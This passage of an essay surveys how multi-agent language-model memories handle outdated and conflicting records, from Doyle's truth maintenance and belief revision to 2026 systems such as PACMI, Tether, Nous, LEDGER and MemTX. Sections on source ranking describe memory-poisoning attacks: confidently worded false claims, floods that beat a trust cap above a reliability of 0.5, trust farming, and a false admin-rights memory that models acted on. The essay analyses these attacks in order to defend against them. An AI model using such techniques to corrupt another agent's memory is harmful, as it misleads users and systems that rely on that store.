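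*Multiagent truth maintenance* (Huhns and Bridgeland, 1991) describes an algorithm that makes each agent's beliefs consistent and shared beliefs consistent across the group, or reports failure if it can't. Two agents can still hold conflicting private beliefs. Malheiro, Jennings and Oliveira (1994) allowed more disagreement in a distributed version of de Kleer's system, where agents may take different views of the same fact as long as each has a justification.

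The arrangement has two weaknesses for agents built on language models. First, the rule about internal beliefs doesn't by itself prevent circular reasoning between two agents. Agent 1 could derive *p* from agent 2's *q* while agent 2 derives *q* from agent 1's *p*, and each statement would count as internal to one of them. Second, Monday's agent must still be running to withdraw its assertion. Once its session ends, its reasons are lost unless it wrote them into the store.

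### Must an agent remember its reasons?

Doyle's system is the standard example of what philosophers call the foundations theory, under which an agent should hold a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. Under the rival coherence theory, of which AGM is the standard example, an agent may keep any belief that fits with its others, regardless of where it came from, and should change its beliefs as little as possible. The store holds r2 as a separate fact. After r1 is withdrawn, a coherence theorist would keep r2 and a foundations theorist would withdraw it.

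*The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors 2011, first published in 1990) contrasts the two theories. Doyle replied to Gärdenfors and to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who had both attacked the foundations theory. One of their objections is that experiments show people rarely remember the reasons for their beliefs. This is a serious problem for a theory of human thought but not for the design of a database, which can keep reasons that a person would forget.

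Harman also objected that the foundations approach discards too many beliefs. Information takes effort to acquire, and a belief may well be true even though its original reason is gone. Doyle answered that reason maintenance is also meant to preserve beliefs. When the reasons allow several sets of beliefs, the program should choose one as close as possible to the current set, although in practice it only approximates this.

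Gärdenfors objected that keeping reasons takes too much computation and that they are partly redundant, because a program can sometimes reconstruct them from the ranking of beliefs by entrenchment. Doyle pointed out that the program has to update the ranking too. If the ranking contains enough information to recover the reasons, updating it takes at least as much computation as updating the reasons would. This seems right, and reasons are also much easier to write down. An agent that has just used r1 to decide about order 841 can record that it did so, but it would have difficulty judging whether r2 is more entrenched than a delivery address.

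Doyle came to share part of the worry about how much work revision takes. Doyle's planning paper warns that requiring a grounded reason for every belief can mean reconsidering all beliefs at each step, and it proposes revising only those worth the effort.

*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* answered both Gärdenfors and Doyle with a proof that the two theories are equivalent, so neither has a mathematical advantage. A coherence theorist can reproduce the withdrawal of r2, but only by recording what r2 depended on somewhere else, such as in the ranking. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, reject the coherence theory's starting point. They argue that no theory can explain belief change from beliefs and their logical relations alone, without the arguments that support those beliefs.

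The foundations theory gives the better rule for derived records like r2. But applying it strictly to a real agent store would remove most records, because they have no recorded reasons. The store can keep these records by treating them as premises, but then no change to a record's real source can ever remove it.

### PACMI and its four states

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply Doyle's idea to the memory of language-model agents. Three of them also worked on MemTX. Since an agent's memory system ranks records instead of simply accepting or rejecting them, PACMI replaces in and out with four states, each of which raises or lowers a record's search score. For questions about the present, the adjustments are:

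| State | Meaning | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Supports current reasoning | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | Depends on something that has changed | +0.04 |
| Historical only | Kept mainly for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | −0.22 |

When new evidence arrives, a language model classifies its relation to each of up to six older records, for example as a duplicate, a refinement, an update or a contradiction. Fixed rules then check the classification. If the new evidence updates an old record, PACMI marks that record as superseded and follows typed links outwards from it. A "supports" link marks the next record as needing verification, and a "used-by" link marks it as historical. The text of the records never changes. In the shop, r4 would supersede r1, r2 would need verification, and a note that an agent had paid the refund because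 of r2 would become historical.

Unlike Doyle's system, PACMI doesn't check whether a record has other support. As Wang, Liu and colleagues describe the procedure, any path from r1 to r2 is enough to change r2's state, so a manager's waiver would not keep r2 active. The effect is mild because agents can still find records that need verification.

When a question arrives, the agent receives the five highest-ranked records with their states. A separate premise check tests whether the question assumes a superseded fact, as in "Since I have 30 days, can I return this on Friday?" If it does, the check adds the old and current facts to the prompt.

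The test set has 100 cases in five domains, including personal profiles and work projects. Each case contains six old records, one piece of new evidence and three questions: one about the present, one that assumes the outdated fact and one about the past. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered the questions and graded the answers, and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the classification and premise checks. The baselines include simple imitations of two published systems, CUPMem and A-Mem. CUPMem supersedes a directly replaced value but doesn't follow the consequences of the change, and A-Mem links related notes.

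| Method | Present | Outdated assumption | Past | All 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Search by meaning and recency | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Model rewrites old records in place | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| CUPMem-style | 0.97 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| A-Mem-style | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| PACMI | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

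PACMI made 3 errors and the A-Mem imitation made 29, a difference far too large to be due to chance. All of the gap comes from the 100 questions with outdated assumptions, and much of PACMI's advantage on them comes from the premise check. Without that check, PACMI got 50 of them wrong instead of 3. The check adds model calls, and PACMI made 400 extra calls over the whole test, compared with 100 for the A-Mem imitation.

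The cascade, the part that comes from truth maintenance, contributed much less. When Wang, Liu and colleagues switched it off, errors over all 300 questions rose from 3 to 11, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). This is weak evidence either way, because the model could usually work out the consequences itself. There were only six old records and the context had room for five, so the new evidence reached the model for 98.7% of questions. In a store with thousands of records, r4 and r2 might never appear in the context together.

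A more serious limitation is that the people who built the test gave PACMI a correct map of which records depended on which, while most of the systems it was compared with received nothing comparable. Every case also had the same chain of two links, so the correct states followed mechanically from the map. PACMI's perfect score for finding affected records therefore shows only that the code works. The test also included no corrections, because in every case the new evidence updated a record that had once been true. No case used PACMI's "derived-from" link, which is the closest match for the relation between r1 and r2.

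The result for rewriting in place doesn't depend on the links, and it is the most useful one in the table for choosing a memory design. A model that overwrote old records answered every question about the present correctly but got 58 of the 100 questions about the past wrong, mostly because the earlier values were gone.

### Tether and the cost of checking

*PACMI* leaves open where the links would come from. Much the same group took up this question in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system called Tether. Its agents publish software packages, among other things, and may publish only what passes verification. Each check uses resources, so an agent with a good memory should be able to skip the ones it has already done. Saving work was also the original purpose of truth maintenance. In de Kleer's toy problem with three yes-or-no choices,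 trying every combination takes 24 time-consuming calculations and ordinary backtracking takes 14, eight of which are avoidable.

The stored result of a check can go out of date without anyone making an error. In one test history, a library called grouse passes verification. Grouse uses a model called aspen, which is signed with a key called onyx. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. Six sessions after that, the user asks to publish grouse. The memory still contains the record that grouse passed, which was true when the agent wrote it, and neither that record nor the request mentions the key. An agent with an ordinary memory published the library.

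Formally, a version *v* of an object passes at time *t* if nothing is wrong with *v* itself and everything it rests on passes too:

pass*ₜ*(*v*) = own*ₜ*(*v*) ∧ pass*ₜ*(*u*₁) ∧ … ∧ pass*ₜ*(*uₖ*)

Here own*ₜ*(*v*) means that *v* has no failure of its own, and *u*₁ to *uₖ* are the versions it directly rests on. A single failure therefore spreads to everything that rests on it, directly or indirectly. An agent that sees only a few retrieved records can't detect this if none of them mentions the failed object, because it would see the same records if the key were still valid.

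Tether records what a verdict depends on when the agent verifies it, because the relevant facts are usually in front of the agent then. When an agent verifies grouse, for example, the facts about aspen and onyx may be in a build log that the user has just pasted. The model that writes the memory lists the exact versions the verdict depends on in a field called "derived_from". Later, before Tether shows the agent a passing verdict, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything along the way has failed, or if the store mentions a newer version of it, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and has to check again. The program makes no model call and never changes the stored verdict.

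Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this on simulated histories from software, research and manufacturing, with 720 requests covering 2,903 objects. The model GPT-6 Luna played every role, including user and agent. The table shows the share of objects that an agent wrongly published when the failure was in something the object depended on, and the average number of checks per object. The plain fact memory is Tether without the links, and Graphiti stores dated facts in a graph.

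| Memory | Wrongly published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain fact memory | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Plain fact memory, all verdicts reset after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether needed 2.54 checks per request, 37% fewer than the 4.05 needed to check everything, and made almost no mistakes of this kind. A-Mem and Graphiti look fairly safe mostly because the agent repeated the checks instead of relying on them. Resetting every verdict after a failure was as safe as Tether but wasted checks on objects unrelated to the failure.

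Even when the plain memory's writer and reader could both see the whole store, the agent wrongly published 25% of the affected objects. Showing the agent the records behind each verdict, so that it could follow the reasons itself, reduced this to 2.6%, compared with 0.3% for Tether. It seems better to let a simple program follow the links than to ask a language model to do it.

These results also bear on Gärdenfors's worry about overhead. Each link takes about 80 bytes, and the links make up 11% of Tether's store. Writing them increased the memory writer's token use by 21%, and following them took less than a tenth of a millisecond per request. Tether's caution is a more noticeable drawback. It withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts on objects that still passed, always because a newer version of something the object used was mentioned in the store.

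Like PACMI, Tether has no equivalent of the manager's waiver. A verdict is withdrawn if any of its listed supports fails. This is correct for software that needs all of its parts, but a store of general facts would also need to allow alternative reasons for the same fact, as Doyle does.

### When nobody recorded the reason

The main objection to all these systems is that a program can't follow a reason that nobody recorded. In the tests above, users stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the check, and Tether's writer captured 99.8% of the links. Real conversations are less orderly, so Wang, Wu and colleagues ran a smaller test in which some dependencies came up in a separate session, before or after the check.

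| When the user stated the dependency | Links captured | Wrongly published, Tether | Wrongly published, plain fact memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the check | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

The agent wrongly published 40 of the 81 affected objects whose chain of reasons was missing a link, but only 1 of the 370 whose chain was complete. These tests covered only explicitly stated dependencies. If an agent uses a record without declaring it, a writer may have nothing to capture. MemTX's repair of derived records also relies on declared dependencies.

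Capturing links also requires a capable model. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as both writer and agent, Tether wrongly published 30% of the affected objects, compared with 78% for the plain memory. A-Mem, Graphiti and Mem0 all stayed below 1%, because this agent hardly used them and checked almost everything. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which captured 99.5% of the links, Tether's rate was 0.6%.

Somebody also has to notice that a reason has failed. In a replay of 24 real security advisories for Go libraries, users sometimes mentioned the advisory only in passing and gave a range of versions. In those cases GPT-6 Luna often failed to mark the affected versions as failing, and the agent published two thirds of the vulnerable libraries, with or without Tether. The services built on those libraries were held back only because the store already mentioned a newer version of each library. Without that precaution,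 Tether would have let through 54% of the services.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify a memory without reasons. Even with a third of the links missing, Tether made about a third as many of these mistakes as the plain memory. The danger is that an agent may mistake an incomplete set of reasons for a complete one and skip a necessary check. A sensible precaution is to let agents reuse a derived record only if its reasons are recorded, and to make them check again otherwise. If even one mistake is unacceptable and links may be missing, Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend checking everything. Resetting all verdicts after a failure is a fallback that takes fewer checks than that and needs no links. In the test with separated dependencies, it led to no wrong publications among 451 affected objects and used 0.85 checks per object, compared with Tether's 0.60. Like Tether, it works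 only if somebody records the failure.

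## Let the credibility of the source decide

Doyle's program can withdraw everything that depends on the web page, but only after somebody has decided that the page is wrong. One way to decide is to look at where each record came from. On this view, a newer record should replace an earlier one only if it comes from a sufficiently credible source. In the shop, r4 therefore replaces r1, but r5 can't replace r4 even though it is newer.

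Each record therefore needs a source rank, a trust level based on the channel the record came through and not on its wording. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a memory that assigns this rank when the record is written. Users' statements and system settings rank high, while web pages, tool output and records from other agents count as untrusted. A program may give its record a lower rank than its own but never a higher one, so an attacker can't promote a record by labelling it "official". Ranks are easy to assign because they don't require judging whether a record is true, but they can't be a complete defence, because a trusted user can be mistaken and an untrusted page can be right.

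### Belief revision without Success

Last write wins corresponds to the Success postulate, so a logic of credible sources has to give up Success. In *Credibility Limited Revision*, Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001) gave it up while keeping as much of the other postulates as possible. Their operation, written *K* ∘ *p*, equals the ordinary revision *K* ∗ *p* if *p* is in the set *C* of credible sentences, and *K* otherwise. For the shop to accept r4 and then reject r5, "14 days" has to be in *C* on Wednesday and "30 days" has to be outside it on Thursday.

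But *C* has to change during the week. If "30 days" had never been credible, the shop would have refused r1 on Monday, when it knew nothing else about the window. Hansson and colleagues prove that the operation satisfies Vacuity exactly when *C* contains every sentence compatible with *K*. So "30 days" should be credible on Monday and stop being credible only once the shop believes the policy.

Makinson's screened revision produces this change automatically. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the agent has a set *X* of potential core beliefs but protects only the ones it currently holds, *X* ∩ *K*. Suppose that for every number *n*, *X* contains "the signed policy gives *n* days" and "if the signed policy gives *n* days, the window is *n* days". On Monday the shop believes the conditionals but hasn't read the policy, so it accepts r1, which contradicts nothing in the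 core. On Wednesday the shop receives a report that the policy gives 14 days. The report is consistent with the core, so the shop accepts it as a core belief and drops the 30-day window. On Thursday the shop rejects r5 because it contradicts the core.

If the company signed a new policy on Friday with a 21-day window, the same protection would make the shop wrongly reject it. Adding dates solves this, because "On Wednesday the policy gave 14 days" can stay in the core forever without contradicting a report about Friday.

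Neither operation takes the source as a separate input. Both treat logically equivalent sentences alike, so *C* can't include "30 days" from the company's lawyer and exclude the same words from a web page unless the source is part of the sentence. Both also accept or reject an input as a whole. A generalisation called selective revision lets the agent accept part of an input by first weakening it with a function *f*: *K* ∘ *p* = *K* ∗ *f*(*p*). Written out in full, r5 might read "the web page gave 30 days on Monday, and the window is 30 days". The shop could keep the first half, which is true and shows that somebody should fix the page.

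### Ranking the sources

*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory that attaches the rank to the record. The system first separates two kinds of conflict. In a credibility conflict, two records make incompatible claims about the same fact, so one should defeat the other. In a coordination conflict, two valid plans cannot both be carried out, as when two agents promise the last replacement kettle to different customers. Neither promise is a false record, so comparing the agents' credibility does not resolve the conflict. LatticeMind keeps both plans visible and plans again, though Zhou and colleagues present this step as an untested safety measure.

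For credibility conflicts about the state of a software project, LatticeMind compares scores based on the type of evidence:

| Evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Code change or emergency fix | 60 |
| Observed configuration | 45 |
| Observation of the running system | 40 |
| Experiment on a separate branch | 25 |
| Human note | 12 |
| Observation marked as stale | 4 |
| Bonus for a recorded code commit | +40 |

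LatticeMind lets a new claim supersede a weaker one, and keeps the new claim as "contested" if it is the weaker of the two. Recency matters only when the scores tie, and a language model breaks any remaining tie. With the signed policy at 60 and the web page at 12, r4 would supersede r1, and r5 would remain in the store as a contested record. The scores are set by hand and produce some odd results. For example, a human note with a commit attached scores 52, so it outranks a direct observation of the running system.

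LatticeMind compares claims only if they concern the same branch and environment. For the shop, this would mean treating a 30-day window in one country and a 14-day window in another as two separate facts. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as a third possibility besides updates and corrections, and warns against using a single newest-wins rule for all three.

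Zhou and colleagues tested LatticeMind, using Qwen3-Max, on 75 examples from ConflictBank, a benchmark of contradictory sources. Three agents each read one source, and the system had to pick the right answer. LatticeMind scored 0.97, against 0.63 for a single agent that read all three sources and 0.61 for a majority vote. The sources had neutral names such as "Source A", so LatticeMind had to infer their credibility from the text, for instance from citations or a source's description of itself. The result is good evidence for settling conflicts when agents write to the store. It is much weaker evidence for ranking by channel, since a false page can also contain citations.

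LatticeMind's software memory scored 0.83 on constructed project histories, against 0.70 for the best running summary. On replayed histories from a real project, it scored 0.51, lower than a one-pass summary, which scored 0.61.

Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, rank sources by channel alone. User messages, tool results and code changes have trust 3, documents have trust 2, and the assistant's own statements have trust 1. A fixed program then applies five rules:

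- Restate: if the value matches the current one, add the new source to its provenance.
- Supersede: if the value differs and its source is at least as trusted, replace the current value.
- Dispute: if the value differs and its source is less trusted, keep it for audit but never show it to the model.
- Introduce: if there is no current value and the source has trust 2 or more, accept the value.
- Hold: if there is no current value and the source has trust 1, wait until a more trusted source states a value.

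On 67 questions where a stale document or the assistant's guess contradicted a better source, GPT-4.1 mini answered 62 correctly with LEDGER's memory and 31 with the whole history in its context. But Islam and colleagues also wrote the test, and every false statement in it came from a document or the assistant, so the result shows that LEDGER follows its trust policy but not that the policy is right. Islam and colleagues also acknowledge that a newer, correct document can't override what a user said earlier.

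The trust scale is also too coarse for the refund example. A web page and a signed policy are both documents, so if both enter the store as documents, they have equal trust and r5 supersedes r4. Any ranked store that breaks ties by recency still uses last write wins within each rank. The shop would need a scale that separates documents that bind the company from those that only describe its rules.

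Applying the ranks seems to be the easy part. LEDGER failed 47 of 512 questions in its main test, and none of the failures came from a misapplied rule. In most of them, the model had missed a fact or couldn't match a question to the right record.

### Weighing the sources

A strict ranking ignores how many lower-ranked records disagree with the top one. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes Nous, a memory that weighs them instead. For each attribute, such as the refund window, Nous stores a probability *P*(*v*) for every possible value *v*. Suppose there are *n* possible values and a record of reliability *r* reports the value *o*. The likelihood of that report is

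*L*(*o* | *v*) = *r* if *v* = *o*, and (1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1) otherwise

and by Bayes' rule the new probability of each value is

*P*′(*v*) = *L*(*o* | *v*) *P*(*v*) / Σ*ᵤ* *L*(*o* | *u*) *P*(*u*)

where the sum runs over all possible values *u*.

Suppose the shop considers only 30-day and 14-day windows, starts with even odds, and gives the web page a reliability of 0.6 and the signed policy 0.9. Record r1 multiplies the odds of 30 days by 0.6/0.4, which makes them 1.5 to 1. r4 divides them by 9, which makes them 1 to 6, and r5 raises them to 1 to 4. On Thursday, the shop still gives the 14-day window a probability of 80%. But r5 shouldn't have changed the odds, because it repeats evidence already counted in r1. Six records copied from the page would outweigh the policy.

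The weights help only if they differ between records. On LoCoMo, where Nous tied with last-write-wins, every record had the same reliability, and most questions were about facts that someone had stated only once or whose latest value was correct. In a simulation without a language model, Nous scored 67 with equal reliabilities, and last-write-wins scored 74. Nous scored 100 when the reliabilities matched how trustworthy each source was.

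Singh then had Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate reliability from wording. Phrases such as "I think" lowered the estimate, and words such as "confirmed" raised it. The test used 60 invented scenarios in which a fact changed or somebody misstated it. The table shows how often each method found the current value.

| Scenario | Last write wins | Most frequent value | Model reads every statement | Nous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
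| Stable fact, false statements mixed in | 42% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Statements of different reliability conflict | 25% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Clean change | 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Recent change | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of these four | 67% | 46% | 90% | 100% |
| Confidence inverted | 42% | 50% | 17% | 0% |

In the last row, the speaker hedged the true value and asserted the false one, and Nous got every case wrong. The perfect scores above it depend on Singh having written those scenarios so that confident statements were true. Confident statements from customers and web pages are less reliably true.

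Anyone who can write to the store can also write confidently. Falsehoods such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified" earned an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged versions. Singh therefore caps the estimate at a level set by the channel:

*r* = min(provenance, content)

Hedged wording can lower a record's reliability, but confident wording can't raise it above the cap for its channel. With a cap of 0.2 on the attacker's channel, 50 false claims never overturned a belief supported by four true ones. Without the cap, one confidently worded false claim was enough to overturn it. One false claim was also enough under last write wins, and ten were enough under a majority vote. When Singh removed the difference in trust between the sources, the attack succeeded every time, so the protection comes from ranking the sources by trust and not from Bayes' rule.

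### Why the defence fails near 0.55

Singh reports that the defence holds against any number of false claims if the channel's trust is at most 0.5, and fails above roughly 0.55. The formula explains both figures. With two possible values, each false claim of reliability *r* multiplies the odds of the falsehood by *r*/(1 − *r*). If the four true claims each have a reliability of 0.9, together they divide the odds by 9⁴, or 6,561. Starting from even odds, 50 false claims have this effect:

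| Reliability of each false claim | Factor per claim | Odds of the falsehood after 50 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 to 6,561 |
| 0.51 | 1.04 | 1 to about 890 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | about 3.5 to 1 |

At a credibility of 0.5, false claims add no weight, however many there are. Just above 0.5, each one adds a little, so an attacker can succeed by making enough of them. At 0.51, for example, 220 false claims would be enough. The figure of 0.55 therefore depends on the number of false claims, and the actual boundary with two possible values is 0.5.

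The boundary is lower when there are more possible values, so a cap that looks safe for a yes-or-no fact may be too high for a price or a date. By the same formula, a claim multiplies the odds of its own value against any single rival by *r*(*n* − 1)/(1 − *r*), which has no effect at *r* = 1/*n*. If the window could be 14, 21 or 30 days, 50 false claims with a reliability of only 0.4 would beat four true ones by about 17 to 1. Nous adds any new value to its list, so an attacker could lower the boundary by first inventing a few more windows.

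The first row of the table is also strange, because at 0.2 each claim cuts the odds of the value it reports to a quarter of what they were, as if the source were usually lying. A web page that gives 30 days is hardly evidence that the window is some other length. Setting the cap for untrusted channels at the neutral point, where a record doesn't change the odds, would make more sense and, by the formula, would also stop the flood.

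### What the cap costs

A cap that blocks false claims from a channel also blocks true ones. When Singh sent correct information through a channel capped at 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. It was 88% in scenarios with few conflicting statements and 21% in noisy ones. One reason may be that, with two possible values, the formula multiplies the odds of the true value by 0.43 for each true report at 0.3, so repeating a correction lowers its estimated probability.

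A small demonstration with a coding assistant had the same drawback. Nous resisted a false web report that the project had changed its database, while a simpler memory that gave the model all the statements did not. But the store cannot distinguish this case from one in which the low-trust channel carries a true correction, and there Nous answered wrongly while the simpler memory was right.

Singh set the trust levels by hand and ran all of these tests on constructed data, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a live system would perform. The protection also works only while a record stays linked to its original source. When a trusted tool passed on the same falsehood and the record received the tool's trust level, the attack succeeded every time.

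### Who sets the ranks

Designers usually set the ranks, and they disagree about which source should come first. LEDGER puts the user first, assuming that users know their own setup. This makes sense for a programmer's assistant but not for the shop, where a customer could overrule the signed policy by writing "my refund window is 60 days". *SEPM* (2026) puts the official state of the environment first, followed by tool observations, checked artifacts and an agent's own inferences. In *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026), a team's memory outranks an individual's, even if the individual's is more recent. If r3 belonged to the team and r4 to the agent that had just read the policy, r3 would outrank r4. *MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging the memories of different agents, compares them by authority, then recency, then the weight of the evidence, but doesn't present this order as settled.

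The shop probably needs a separate ranking of sources for each subject. A customer is the best source for a delivery address but a poor one for the refund window, for which the best source is the policy.

The ranks could also come from experience. *Σ-Mem* (2026) tracks how reliable each agent has been on each type of task, updating as results come in. In *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), trust in a record rises by 0.03 after a successful task and falls by 0.05 after a failed one, so it rises on average only if more than 62.5% of tasks succeed. Using experience lets an obscure source earn a better rank, but a task can succeed for reasons unrelated to the record. A refund granted under r1 looks like a success until somebody audits it. An attacker could also supply accurate records until its rank was high enough for a false one to be accepted.

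Whoever sets the ranks, a program should enforce them, because language models often ignore them. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini, a false memory that an employee called Alice had administrator rights. The models wrongly granted 81% of the requests, whether the memory just stated the claim or cited a "system of record" for it. Attributing the claim to "a user" made a large difference for only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell to 47%. Calling the claim "probably" true had a much larger effect, lowering the rate to between 0 and 40%. In a related test, labeling the memory as unverified had no effect on two of the five models. LEDGER avoids this problem by keeping disputed values away from the model. Even an enforced rule has gaps. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* found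 in its tests that falsehoods could still enter a shared store that judged records by the authority of their source.

### How a low-ranked source can be heard

The most serious objection to ranking is that it can keep an old mistake or an outdated fact in place indefinitely. Suppose the company extends its window to 21 days on Friday and updates the web page before anyone files the new policy. An agent reads the page and correctly writes "21 days", but r4 outranks the new record.

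Repetition shouldn't be enough to change that. In *On the Logic of Iterated Non-prioritised Revision*, Booth (2005) studied a version of screened revision in which an input that contradicts a fixed core has no effect, however often it is repeated. Booth finds this reasonable when a single source is repeating itself, as in r1 and r5. One might expect reports from separate sources to loosen the core gradually.

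A rejected report can become useful later. In Booth's example, a six-year-old comes home and says that King Gustav had lunch at school. The parent dismisses the story, then sees on the news that the king made a surprise visit to a local school that day. The parent can reconsider only by remembering what the child said. An agent can't reconsider a rejected report if its store has deleted the record, which is a good reason to keep such records as contested or disputed. Booth adds a second operation that revises the core itself, so no belief has to be permanent.

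It seems best to let a low-ranked record prompt a new check without overriding the higher-ranked record. SEPM already requires a fresh observation when equally ranked sources disagree. The shop could extend this rule to any record that contradicts a higher-ranked one and is based on a newer observation. The agent that reads "21 days" on Friday would then leave r4 in force but trigger another check of the policy. r5 wouldn't trigger one, provided the store had recorded that it came from Monday's reading. The main drawback is the extra checking, which an attacker could increase by deliberately starting disputes.

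## Check new records before other agents can rely on them

Ranking sources helps a store choose between two records, but it doesn't stop an agent from acting on a new record before anyone has compared it with the others. On Monday, the agent handling order 841 could use r1 as soon as another agent had written it. MemTX, a protocol by Li and colleagues, is designed to prevent this. Its central claim is that "a memory write is not a belief commit". It sets separate rules for four steps: recording an observation, accepting it as a belief, acting on it and repairing the damage if it proves false.

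The idea comes from databases, where a program groups its changes into a transaction. Other programs normally see the changes only once the transaction commits. If it aborts, the changes never take effect.

### From draft to accepted record

When an agent opens a transaction in MemTX, the system takes a snapshot of the records the agent can see at that moment. Whatever the agent then writes is a draft, which other agents normally can't see. When the agent asks to commit, the system runs four checks on each draft, in this order:

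1. Evidence: the writer's confidence or the source's authority must reach its threshold.
2. Time: the record's validity period must include the present.
3. Conflict: the draft must not lose to another record about the same matter.
4. Ancestors: none of the records behind the draft, however indirectly, may be awaiting retraction.

In MemTX, a record moves from raw to tentative (a draft), then to validated, then to committed. If the transaction's declared purpose is an action outside the system, such as a refund, the record also becomes action-safe, the highest state. If a draft fails a check, MemTX keeps it out of use and notes the reason.

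Hiding agents' drafts from each other raised the success rate from 69% to 80% in a scripted run of 90 test cases, with no language model involved. Stricter limits on what agents could read brought no further improvement.

But none of the four checks compares a record with anything outside the store. On Monday the store held nothing else about the refund window, so r1 would have passed all four if the agent was reasonably confident. r2 would have passed too, and the shop could have paid the refund. MemTX protects agents from drafts and contradictions, but it accepts a false record that no other record contradicts.

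### The conflict rule

Two values with separate validity periods can both stay. Otherwise, MemTX checks whether the conflicting record was committed after the draft's transaction began. If it was, the draft aborts as a late write, whatever its source. If the draft isn't late, it supersedes the old record if it has higher authority and aborts if it has lower authority. If two different sources have equal authority, MemTX quarantines the draft for a user to review.

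Suppose the signed policy has more authority than the web page, and no record has an end date. The result then depends on when each agent opened its transaction:

| Draft | Snapshot taken | Rival committed since then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| r4, "14 days" | Wednesday | None | Higher authority, so r4 supersedes r1 |
| r5, "30 days" | Monday | r4 | Late, so r5 aborts |
| r5, "30 days" | Thursday | None | Lower authority, so r5 aborts |
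| r4, "14 days" | Monday, before r1 | r1 | Late, so r4 aborts |

If the shop gave the page and the policy equal authority, r5 would go into quarantine in the Thursday case.

The rule works poorly in the last row. An agent starts looking for the signed policy on Monday morning and finds it on Wednesday, but a colleague has meanwhile copied the web page (r1). The rule rejects the agent's record (r4) as late, even though its evidence is better. The agent can try again in a new transaction. The new snapshot contains r1, so r4 is no longer late, and r4's authority lets it replace r1. If the agent does try again, the only harm is the delay.

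The agent could also read the policy first and open the transaction only when it is ready to write. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) recommends a similar design, in which all slow work, such as model calls and gathering evidence, happens before a short transaction that only checks whether everything is still current. In MemTX, though, this would weaken the lateness check, which measures the age of the transaction, not the age of the evidence. An r5 written in a fresh transaction on Thursday wouldn't count as late, even though it is based on Monday's reading.

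Lateness is also a crude test of whether anything important has changed. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) ran 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, such as deleting a file or granting a role, while another program changed the data. Checking for any newer version of the target blocked 80% of the operations that were still safe, while checking the specific conditions that made each operation safe blocked none. Both checks stopped every unsafe operation in the main test, but the condition check missed all five extra hazards that its written conditions didn't cover, while the version check caught three. For r4, a condition check would test whether anything since Monday casts doubt on the signed policy, and a copy of a web page doesn't.

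### Acting on a record and repairing the damage

MemTX divides tools into reversible and irreversible ones, and it blocks calls to irreversible tools while any draft, including the agent's own, is pending outside the transaction's snapshot. An agent that has drafted r2 therefore can't pay the refund until r2 has committed or aborted. If the transaction is for an external action, its snapshot must also contain at least one action-safe record.

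However, any action-safe record opens the gate, even one unrelated to the action, so a checked delivery address could allow a refund. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) ties the test to the action. Its system lists the states of the world that are still plausible and allows an action only if it would be safe in all of them. Otherwise, it looks for a low-effort check that could rule out the dangerous states, or falls back on a cautious option such as asking for approval. In a simulation without a language model, acting on the most plausible state was unsafe in 41.2% of cases. The system reduced this to 2.6%, with an average of 0.55 checks per case. The main simulation always included the true state among the initial candidates, though the system sometimes wrongly ruled it out. A real system can't guarantee that the true state will be on the initial list. On Monday, someone would have had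 to consider that the web page might be out of date.

If r1 later proves false, an agent can revoke it. MemTX then revokes r2 and quarantines the summary r3, which agents can rebuild from sound records. It also logs actions that depended on r1, marking reversible ones for compensation and irreversible ones, such as the refund, as leaked effects. Someone still has to do the repair in both cases. Unlike a truth maintenance system, MemTX doesn't check whether a record has other support, so it would revoke r2 even if a manager's waiver also supported it.

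In Li and colleagues' description, only an abort or a revocation starts this process, so when r4 supersedes r1, r2 stays in force until somebody also revokes r1. This is reasonable when r4 is an update, but the need to revoke r1 is easy to overlook when r4 is a correction.

Li and colleagues also had a program explore 5.5 million possible states of the protocol, with up to four records and three simultaneous transactions. It found no state in which an accepted record still depended on a revoked one. Checking this property had earlier exposed a bug in which an aborted transaction left some derived records untouched. The search result is good evidence that the software follows its rules, at least in small stores.

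### How MemTX performed

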